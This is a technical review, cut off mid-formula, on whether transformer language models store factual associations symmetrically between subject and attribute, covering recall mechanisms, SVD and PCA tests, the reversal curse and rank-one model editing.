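# Symmetry between subject and attribute encodings in factual recall in transformer models

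## Facts, subject and attribute roles, and four meanings of symmetry

A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must hold a link between the two names in its weights. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here (France, capital, Paris). Many papers call the attribute the "object". In a forward query, the model is given the subject and has to supply the attribute. A reverse query, such as "Paris is the capital of", swaps these roles. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The question of symmetry is whether a transformer stores the link in a form that works for both queries or has to learn each direction separately. The answer affects how far a model can use a fact outside the wording of its training text, and whether a correction to the fact will hold in a reverse query.

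Subject and attribute are roles in the triple, and word order does not determine them. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" express the same triple in opposite orders. The notation in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) numbers the two entities by order of mention and allows either one to be the subject.

### What a transformer computes

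A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector from an embedding table. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each layer adds to the vector, so a hidden state is a running sum of what all earlier layers wrote at that position.

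Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It has several heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, multiplies the hidden states by its own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the receiving position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

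Many researchers interpret the MLP matrices as a memory. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024) explains the idea with a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. The matrix is the sum of the products $v_i k_i^T$, one for each pair. If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the matrix by $k_i$ returns exactly $v_i$. In a language model, the key would stand for a subject and the value for something about it.

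The positions an attention head can use depend on how the model is trained. An autoregressive model, such as GPT, learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and a "causal mask" sets every attention weight on a later position to zero. A masked language model, such as BERT, has no causal mask and learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so an experimenter can hide either name in "Paris is the capital of France" without changing the rest of the sentence. With an autoregressive model, the missing name has to come last. The reverse query therefore needs a new sentence, and a difference in scores between the two queries may partly reflect the new wording.

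### How an autoregressive model recalls an attribute

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed the account of recall that most later work starts from. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

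In the early layers, the hidden state at "Music" gathers many attributes of the company, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. It happens at the last token of the subject because the causal mask prevents earlier subject tokens from drawing on the whole name. The words "is owned by" come later, so nothing at that position indicates which attribute will be needed. To measure enrichment, the team converted hidden states into vocabulary tokens with the model's output step, took the top 50, and calculated the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share approached 50% at the last subject token in the upper layers. When the team zeroed the updates of ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%.

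Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the final position, "by". Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking attention from the final position to chosen tokens over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop peaked in later layers. The relation information therefore arrives before the subject information.

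In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position then extract the requested attribute from the enriched state at "Music". For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the attention update in at least one layer, decoded on its own, had the model's final answer as its top token. For MLP updates, the figure was 31.3%. In the attention cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than copy that state's top-ranked token.

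The Wikipedia count is only a loose measure of facts, since it includes any word that appears near the subject, and nearly a third of the queries showed no extraction by attention at all. The order of events has held up better than the details. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined the extraction step, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found several mechanisms whose outputs add up. For "Germany has capital city", some heads attend to "Germany" and promote things connected with Germany, whichever relation the prompt states. Similarly, a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt asks for his country. Other heads attend to the relation words and promote capitals in general, such as London and Rome, largely regardless of the country. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the final position also promote capitals in general. The model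 answers "Berlin" because the contributions coincide on that token. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains a similar one-layer construction, in which one head promotes every attribute of the requested type and another filters out those that do not belong to the subject.

The location of enrichment is less settled. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention layers contribute more in models built on Qwen. One of their three interventions did not support this, which they attributed to the intervention being too weak. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the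 model to answer correctly, using 2,000 prompts on each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about four facts in five a second, deeper set of layers was also enough. It is unknown whether the models normally use this second set, because the experimenters had to disturb the computation to find it.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) questions the interpretation of the MLP as a memory. The team trained a one-layer transformer on random one-to-one pairings of subjects with attributes. After training, each subject's embedding held a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the MLP only selected the one matching the relation. When the team froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the MLP also worked on new pairings.

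All these versions give subject and attribute different roles. The model reads the subject from the prompt, assembles it from several tokens and enriches it, but it only predicts the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues offer this difference as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, a model's failure to answer the reverse query about a fact it learned only in the forward order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented this failure. Chughtai and colleagues reason that training on "A is B" strengthens a route from A to B, while a route from B to A would use different components. They add that modern models use separate matrices to read tokens in and write tokens out, so A as input and A as output are different vectors. This is true of many models, but some reuse the embedding table as the output matrix. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence indirect, and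 they ran no reverse queries to test the explanation.

### Answer, state, map and weight symmetry

Researchers have used "symmetry" for several properties of a model, four of which need separate names because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

Answer symmetry is a property of a model's behaviour. A model has it for France and Paris if it completes "The capital of France is" and "Paris is the capital of" about equally well, though failing at both does not count. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of cases where both answers are right by the number where at least one is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that gives a pair one point if both answers are right and zero otherwise,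 then averages over all pairs. Suppose a model answers both queries correctly for 10 countries out of 100 and neither for the rest. The ratio is undefined for the 90 failures and 100% without them, while the average is 10%. The ratio is closer to what answer symmetry means, because the average also depends on how much the model has learned.

State symmetry holds if a fact produces similar hidden states whether France is the subject, as in (France, capital, Paris), or Paris is, as in (Paris, capital of, France). To test this, a researcher would run a prompt for each version and compare the hidden states at matching positions and layers.

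Map symmetry concerns the map from one entity to the other. Suppose a matrix turns the model's vector for France into its vector for Paris. Map symmetry holds if one fixed operation on that matrix, such as taking its transpose (swapping rows and columns) or its inverse, gives a matrix that takes Paris back to France. A single fact cannot test this, because for any two nonzero vectors there is a matrix that takes one to the other. The same operation must also work for other pairs, such as Spain and Madrid or Japan and Tokyo, preferably pairs not used to fit the matrix.

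Weight symmetry means that a square weight matrix in the model is close to its own transpose. For example, Geva and colleagues multiply an attention head's matrix by the embedding table on both sides, which produces a table of how strongly the head promotes each token when it attends to a given token. If the head's matrix is symmetric, the head promotes Paris when attending to France as strongly as it promotes France when attending to Paris. If a separate output matrix replaces the embedding table on one side, these two values can differ even when the head's matrix is exactly symmetric.

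A toy memory shows that none of these properties guarantees another. Let $f$ and $p$ be the vectors a query supplies for France and Paris, and let $f'$ and $p'$ be two more vectors. All four have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The toy model multiplies the supplied vector by a single matrix, and its output step decodes $p$ or $p'$ as "Paris" and $f$ or $f'$ as "France".

| Matrix | Answer | State | Map | Weight |
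|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p'f^T + f'p^T$ | yes | no | no | no |
| $p'f^T + p'p^T$ | no | yes | no | no |
| $pf^T$ | no | no | yes | no |
| identity matrix | no | no | no | yes |

The matrix $p'f^T + f'p^T$ holds two unrelated entries, one for each direction. It gives the correct output for both queries, but the transpose of its forward entry maps $p$, the input for the reverse query, to zero. A model that answers perfectly in both directions may therefore have learned the fact twice.

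With $p'f^T + p'p^T$, both queries end in the same state, so the output step produces "Paris" for both. The same constraint applies to real transformers, where identical hidden states at the final position of the last layer give identical predictions. Complete state symmetry at that point therefore rules out answer symmetry, and a useful shared state would have to occur earlier in the computation or at another position.

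The transpose of $pf^T$ would map Paris to France without error, but a model's ordinary forward pass never applies the transpose, so the reverse query returns nothing. The identity matrix is symmetric, but it maps France to itself rather than to Paris.

Several of these symmetries can also occur together without determining how the fact is stored. The matrix $pf^T + fp^T$ has answer, map and weight symmetry, but it consists of two entries, and deleting either one leaves the other unchanged.

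### What counts as a valid reversal

A fair reverse query asks about the same fact, but swapping the two names in a sentence usually doesn't produce one. Swapping them in "The capital of France is Paris" gives "The capital of Paris is France", which is false. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, classify relations by how the swap affects them. "Borders" is symmetric because if France borders Spain, Spain borders France. They call "part of" antisymmetric because the swapped statement contradicts the original. They tested whether models could tell the two kinds apart, and RoBERTa-Large scored no better than chance. After retraining on as few as 48 examples, it scored 100%, even when meaningless codes replaced the names. The task evidently depends on the wording of the relation and requires no stored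 facts, so success at it is little evidence that a model can get from Paris to France.

For a relation that is not symmetric, the reverse query must name the inverse relation, such as "capital of" for "has capital" or "child of" for "parent of". Mruthyunjaya and colleagues define two relations as inverse when they link the same two entities in opposite order. They selected such pairs by how often the pattern occurs in a database, and one of the resulting pairs was "instance of" and "has part". Paris is an instance of a city, but the class of cities does not have Paris as a part in the way that a car has wheels. A model's failure on such an item may therefore not be a real error.

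The phrase "B is A" can mislead in a similar way, because "is" can express either identity or membership in a class. Berglund and colleagues justify the step from "A is B" to "B is A" by the symmetry of identity. This is valid for "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", because the description fits exactly one person, but not for "Paris is a city", because many other places are cities. Berglund and colleagues meant each description of their invented celebrities to fit only one person. They also found that models readily make the valid inference when "A is B" is in the prompt, so an inability to reason about identity would not explain the models' failures, which concern facts stored in the weights.

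Even with the right inverse relation, a reverse query may have more than one correct answer. "Monet was born in the country of" has one correct completion, but "A person born in France is" has millions, including Claude Monet and Édith Piaf. If a test accepts only "Piaf", it will mark "Monet" wrong and make the reverse direction look worse than it is. Capitals are convenient because the relation is nearly one-to-one, though South Africa has three. For other relations, an experimenter can accept any true answer, or check whether the model gives the right name a higher probability than a random one.

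Many-to-one relations also limit map symmetry. If a matrix sends the vectors for Monet and Piaf, who were both born in France, to the same vector for France, no inverse can recover the difference between them. In the toy memory, the transpose maps France to the sum of the two vectors, which doesn't single out either person.

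## How SVD and PCA compare the two sides of a fact

A trained weight matrix holds thousands or millions of numbers, and none is specific to France, so a researcher can't find the link between France and Paris in a single entry, as in the toy memory. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a list of input directions, each paired with one output direction, which researchers can use to look for map symmetry and weight symmetry. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same mathematics to a collection of hidden states, and researchers can use it to test for state symmetry. Testing answer symmetry requires neither method, since an experimenter can run both queries.

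### Singular value decomposition

Every matrix $W$ has a factorisation

$$W = U\Sigma V^T = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns $u_i$ of $U$. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_i$, which are never negative and are usually listed from largest to smallest. Multiplying $W$ by a hidden state $x$ takes the dot product of $x$ with each $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. If $W$ maps subjects to attributes, the $v_i$ are its subject-side directions and the $u_i$ are its attribute-side directions. The transpose, $V\Sigma U^T$, swaps the two sides and keeps the singular values.

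SVD recovers individual facts only under favourable conditions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) applies the linear associative memory to facts, with each key encoding a subject together with a relation. If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and the same is true of the values, the memory's sum of products is already an SVD with one term per fact. But all its singular values equal 1, so the SVD is not unique. A memory that sends France to Paris and Spain to Madrid also sends the sum of France and Spain to the sum of Paris and Madrid, and the difference between the countries to the difference between the capitals. An SVD program may return these two mixtures, rescaled to length one, instead of the two facts. Nearly equal singular values cause a similar problem, because a little noise then determines which mixture the program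 returns.

### A matrix that works in one direction

Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that represent France, Spain, Paris and Madrid. The matrix

$$W = e_3e_1^T + 0.5\,e_4e_2^T$$

stores France's capital with strength 1 and Spain's with strength 0.5. Because the strengths differ, SVD separates the two facts. For France and Paris,

$$We_1 = e_3, \qquad We_3 = 0, \qquad W^Te_3 = e_1$$

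As with $pf^T$ in the toy memory, the matrix contains the information for the reverse query, but the forward pass never applies the transpose that would retrieve it. Even the transpose is imperfect for the weaker fact, because $W$ maps Spain's vector to half of Madrid's, and $W^T$ maps that result back to a quarter of Spain's. This is one reason some researchers use a low-rank inverse instead.

Adding the transpose to $W$ gives a matrix that maps in both directions, since $(W+W^T)e_1 = e_3$ and $(W+W^T)e_3 = e_1$. This matrix has four nonzero entries, while $W$ has two.

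The SVDs of these two matrices differ in an obvious way. $W$ reads from the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ and writes to the plane of $e_3$ and $e_4$, which is perpendicular to it. $W+W^T$ reads from and writes to the same four-dimensional space. It is therefore tempting to measure how far the input and output subspaces overlap and to treat a large overlap as a sign that the matrix can reverse its facts. A cycle shows why this fails:

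$$C = e_2e_1^T + e_3e_2^T + e_1e_3^T$$

Suppose the three vectors now stand for the morning, afternoon and night shifts, and $C$ maps each shift to the next. The input and output subspaces are identical, but $C$ gives the wrong answer to the reverse query. The shift before the afternoon ($e_2$) is the morning ($e_1$), but $Ce_2 = e_3$, which is the night.

A matrix can also give correct answers without overlap. The first toy matrix in the previous section, $p'f^T + f'p^T$, gives the right output for both queries even though its input and output subspaces are perpendicular, because the output step decodes $p'$ and $f'$ rather than the input vectors $p$ and $f$. Overlap shows only whether a matrix could use its own outputs as inputs. Checking for weight symmetry requires comparing $W$ with $W^T$ entry by entry, and $C$ fails that comparison.

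The one-way behaviour of $W$ is also a property of this matrix, not of transformers in general. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP can return any one of subject, relation and attribute when given the other two. The construction assumes that each relation links different subjects to different attributes, and it needs three hidden units for every possible subject-attribute pair, or 120,000 for 200 countries and 200 capitals. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

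Subspaces in real models seldom coincide or stand exactly perpendicular, so researchers describe their overlap with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the two subspaces, a result by Björck and Golub gives

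$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_S^TQ_T)$$

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two planes in three dimensions. One is spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the other by $e_1$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The singular values of $Q_S^TQ_T$ are 1 and ½, so the angles are 0°, for the shared direction $e_1$, and 60°. For $W$ both angles are 90°, and for $C$ all three are 0°.

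### Trained weight matrices

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses principal angles to compare a model's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, comparing the left singular vectors with each other and the right singular vectors with each other. A test for symmetry would compare the left and right singular vectors of the same matrix. This works for an attention head, because its value and output matrices multiply to a square matrix whose inputs and outputs are both in the hidden-state space. The second MLP matrix alone cannot be tested this way, because its input is the MLP's internal activity, which usually has many more dimensions than the hidden state. The angle between its left and right singular vectors is therefore undefined.

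Researchers can interpret a singular vector by multiplying it by the output matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. The tutorial *six and a half intuitions for svd* cites evidence that the main directions of transformer weight matrices align with meaningful directions in the hidden states. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each input direction in an MLP matrix of the GPT-2 models as a "detector" and the linked output direction as an "effector", and estimates how much each pair contributes to a prediction. Such a pair need not correspond to a fact, because an output direction could promote city names such as London, Rome and Paris without encoding which country each city belongs to.

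Franco, Loughridge and Crovella investigated when singular vectors should match the features a model uses in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They studied the matrix that sets a head's attention weights. This matrix doesn't carry attributes between positions, so their results apply to facts only by analogy. In their simplest case, the head has to attend when the receiving token contains one feature, $x$, and the token it attends to contains another, $y$. They proved that training produces a matrix with a single SVD term, whose singular vectors point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y$. $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ record how the features on each side correlate, and the inverses correct for this. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the correction disappears and the singular vectors match the features exactly. With features as unevenly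 spread as they estimated for GPT-2, the match in their toy model remained good, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75.

They could not observe the features of a real language model directly, so they tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of the attention a head gives a token, as they should if the match holds. In Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough for the heads they examined. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so the pattern depends on the vectors' particular directions. The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* also found signs of learning at the lower end of the spectrum, by comparing pretrained weight matrices with what random numbers would produce.

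A comparison that uses only the directions with the largest singular values can therefore miss the ones that matter. Using every direction doesn't help either, because the left and right singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix each span the whole space, so every principal angle is 0° whatever the matrix stores.

### Overlapping subject vectors

The toy calculations assumed perpendicular subject vectors. Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) tested this assumption in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* by measuring the angles between pairs of input vectors to the second MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B. For randomly selected tokens, the vectors were fairly close to perpendicular, as a linear associative memory requires. The vectors for subject tokens in factual recall were significantly further from perpendicular. Gupta and colleagues therefore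 warn that editing one fact may disturb related ones. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Cabannes and colleagues that also links correlations between embeddings to interference between stored associations.

Overlap of this kind makes reading by transpose less reliable. Suppose the unit vectors for France and Spain, $f$ and $s$, have a dot product of 0.8, while those for Paris and Madrid, $p$ and $m$, are perpendicular. The memory $W = pf^T + ms^T$ gives $W^Tp = f$, whose dot product is 1 with $f$ and 0.8 with $s$. If $f$ and $s$ were perpendicular, these scores would be 1 and 0. With the smaller margin, a little noise is enough to change the answer from France to Spain. The forward query has the same small margin, because $Wf = p + 0.8m$.

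Training can repair the forward direction by making $W$ respond only to the part of $f$ that $s$ lacks. The transpose then returns this part, which still separates France from Spain in a dot product. But its cosine similarity with $f$ is only 0.6, so it would be a poor substitute for France's own vector in later layers. Gupta and colleagues did not study reversal, so the angle measurements leave it unclear how much this matters in practice. The transpose of the second MLP matrix would also yield a pattern of MLP activity, so a researcher would still have to work out which subject produces it.

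### A PCA test with hidden states

SVD of a weight matrix describes what the matrix would do to any input, while PCA describes the hidden states that actually occur. To do PCA, the researcher puts $n$ hidden states into the rows of a matrix, subtracts their mean from each row, and takes the SVD of the result, $H = U\Sigma V^T$. Here the columns of $V$ are the principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and $\sigma_i^2/n$ is the variance along the $i$-th component.

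A PCA test of whether a model represents entities similarly in both roles could run as follows:

1. Choose a set of entities, such as 50 countries, and write several sentences with each as the subject and several with each as the attribute.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of the name, at one layer, and average over the sentences to get one vector for each country in each role.
3. Subtract the mean of the 50 subject vectors from each subject vector, and do the same for the attribute vectors.
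4. Run PCA separately on the two sets and keep the same number of leading components from each.
5. Compute the principal angles between the two resulting subspaces.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) applies nearly the same procedure to image-recognition networks. The study averages responses over 30 levels of one quantity and seven bins of another, centres them, and runs a separate PCA for each quantity. It keeps one or two components per quantity, which cover more than 90% of the relevant variance in most cases, and reports the smallest principal angle between the subspaces. For facts, all the angles are needed, because the smallest alone could mislead if two subspaces shared only one direction, such as one that separates European countries from Asian ones.

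The comparison also needs a random baseline, made with random subspaces of the same dimensions or with randomised data. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged a prominent result about the geometry of concepts by obtaining similar results from random baselines.

Shuffling the pairs as a further control, so that France as a subject is matched with, say, Japan as an attribute, has no effect on principal angles. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) points out that principal angles compare whole subspaces and do not require matched items, and reordering a matrix's rows leaves its principal components unchanged. The shuffled control therefore needs a measure that uses the pairs. A researcher could fit a rotation from subject vectors to attribute vectors on 40 countries and check, for the other ten, how often the rotated subject vector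 is closest to the same country's attribute vector. This should happen clearly more often than after shuffling.

The test as described matches an entity with itself. To test state symmetry, a researcher would match the hidden states for the two versions of a whole fact instead.

### Other causes of similarity

Hidden states usually share a large component, which can make unrelated entities look similar. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared component and to the other vector's own component, their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. This is high even though the entity-specific components don't match at all. Subtracting the mean over many entities removes the shared component.

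Word order is harder to control for. In "The capital of France is Paris", the subject comes before the attribute, so a component that seems to separate the roles may only record which name came first. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports a component of this kind in Llama2-7B. The prompts listed the contents of several boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked about one box. In the middle layers, a leading component ordered the boxes by when the text mentioned them. Moving the first box's state one step along this component could change the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps could change it to "map", the third item. To distinguish order of mention from position in the text, Dai and colleagues also put filler words at the front or repeated a dummy pair, which moves a name later in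 the text without changing its rank among the different names.

An experimenter can write each fact with the subject first and with the attribute first, then subtract a separate mean for each combination of role and order. Even then, the encoding of the first name in a sentence cannot depend on the second in an autoregressive model, because of the causal mask. An attribute that the model has yet to predict has no token of its own, and the relevant state is at the last word of the query. A study therefore has to specify whether "Paris as attribute" means the word in the text or the prediction.

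The name itself is another source of similarity. "France" starts from the same embedding in either role, and because each layer only adds to the hidden state, traces of that embedding can persist. The two states would therefore show some resemblance even in a model that had learned no facts about France. Names with no stored facts provide a baseline for this effect. A better test is to teach a model invented facts about invented people and measure whether the similarity increases during training.

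PCA may also reflect only which words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the principal components of word embeddings from a table of how often each pair of words appears in the same stretch of text, relative to chance. If how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, the theory predicts that the months form a circle, and both word embeddings and language models show one. The table is the same when the two words swap places, so it doesn't record the direction of the relation between France and Paris. We would therefore expect the two names to have similar embeddings even if no model had learned which is the capital of which.

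Removing the sentences that mention both names would not solve this. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia statistics covering 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle. Seasonal words such as "ski" were enough to restore the order. Words like "Seine" could connect France and Paris in the same way. A closer comparison would use pairs that co-occur about as often but have a different relation, such as France and Lyon. Another option is to measure how much of the overlap already exists in simple word embeddings. The theory covers only word embeddings, while language models also adjust their hidden states to context. For example, the arrangement of their hidden states for the months becomes more circular over the layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

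### Variance and causal importance

PCA ranks directions by variance, which can be a poor guide to what a model uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex, and classified unseen inputs perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%, and only the simple one showed clearly in the leading principal components. The representations of a network trained on both tasks also closely resembled those of a network trained only on the simple task, but were very unlike those of one trained only on the complex task. For facts, geography could similarly dominate the leading components, with the directions that link each country to its capital ranked far lower.

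Apollo Research raised a more general form of this concern in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, arguing that methods which decompose hidden states in isolation are likely to find features of the states' statistics instead of the features the model computes with. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B. The model arranges the months in a circle, so it might answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving around it. To find out, the team trained a matrix $R$ whose columns span a small subspace and replaced only the part of a hidden state $h_o$ inside it with the corresponding part from another prompt, $h_c$:

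$$h = h_o + R(R^Th_c - R^Th_o)$$

Transferring this part from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. The reverse transfer, from "six months after August" into an addition, produced 14. The model evidently adds ordinary numbers first, then converts the sum into a month. At the final position, where the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, a circle could not be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25.

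The same intervention could test whether the model uses the same state to recall a fact in both directions. A researcher would find a subspace in a middle layer that carries the fact in forward queries such as "The capital of France is", then insert the part of the hidden state inside this subspace into the reverse query "Madrid is the capital of". If the model changes its answer from "Spain" to "France", and a random subspace of the same size has no such effect, the two directions share a state. If nothing changes, the directions may be separate, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position.

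## Recall and editing tested in both directions

To test answer symmetry, an experimenter can teach a model a fact in one order and ask for it in the other. Berglund and colleagues did this in 2023 with invented celebrities, whom no earlier training text could have mentioned. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the team paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, giving each fact in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

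The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could recall the facts only in the order it was trained on. When newly worded prompts kept that order, it gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. The second score was lower partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the prompts reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

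A model with zero accuracy could still have learned a weak association that makes the right name more likely, but not likely enough to be its answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues prompted the models with descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. In eleven runs, the right name scored slightly lower. The runs reuse the same 30 names, so this isn't good evidence that training suppressed the right answers, but it shows no sign of partial learning either.

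The pattern held with a larger dataset, with different training settings and with Llama-7b. It also held when the training data included other invented people whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that a fact in one order makes the reverse likely.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences differs from how a model learns most of its facts, so Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. When the input was A and the output B, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A.

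Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when asked about her. The 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied in the first.

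This test is weaker evidence than the one with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 models without this training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### The lookup-table argument

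Nanda, one of the three researchers behind *Summing Up The Facts*, wrote in September 2023 that he found the result unsurprising. To name Tom Cruise's mother, he reasoned, a transformer's weights must pick out one name from all possible inputs and connect it to another from all possible outputs, at a single token position. In his sketch, early attention heads copy "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". An MLP neuron that responds to this combination then promotes "Mary" as the next token and "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" as the two after it, and late attention heads carry these to the positions where the model outputs them.

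The next step, which matches the explanation in *Summing Up The Facts*, is that a model reads and writes a name with different weights. It reads names through the MLPs' input weights in early layers and writes them through the MLPs' output weights, mostly in later layers. The reverse query therefore needs a different neuron that detects Mary Lee Pfeiffer and writes "Tom Cruise". In Nanda's account, training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives this neuron no signal, so he regards the two directions as separate entries in a lookup table, like $p'f^T$ and $f'p^T$ in the toy memory.

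Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which a training step on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A but need not add information about A to its representation of B.

The argument also explains why models succeed when the fact is in the prompt. An attention head can then find "Tom Cruise" in the text and copy it, so the model doesn't need a stored entry.

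Nanda's conclusion depends on the assumptions that each fact has its own weights, that these weights work in one direction, and that a name's input vector is unrelated to its output vector. The last assumption is doubtful for models that reuse the embedding table as the output matrix, because a training step that makes "Mary" more likely after "Tom Cruise" also changes the input vector for "Mary".

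Nanda added that he could see no reasonable way to implement the symmetry at all. This is too strong as a claim about what weights can do, because the MLP construction described earlier answers queries in both directions. His claim about what training produces is easier to defend, but Berglund and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model could learn to store A and B symmetrically from many facts in both orders.

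In the online discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper, one commenter compared separate storage to a "denormalized" database, which keeps a full copy of an address with each user, so correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. A normalized database keeps a single copy that all the users point to. Another commenter proposed training on reversed text. Nanda agreed that this would work but thought it would sidestep the problem, much as adding every fact in both orders would.

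### Editing a fact from the subject's side

The database analogy can be tested with model editing, which changes a fact by altering weights directly. If a model keeps a separate copy of a fact for each direction, editing one copy should leave the other unchanged.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from 2022, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, describe its steps. Suppose the aim is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME first computes a key $k_*$, the MLP's internal activity at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that, as the MLP's output at this token, makes the model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is" close to the original ones. Finally,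 ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

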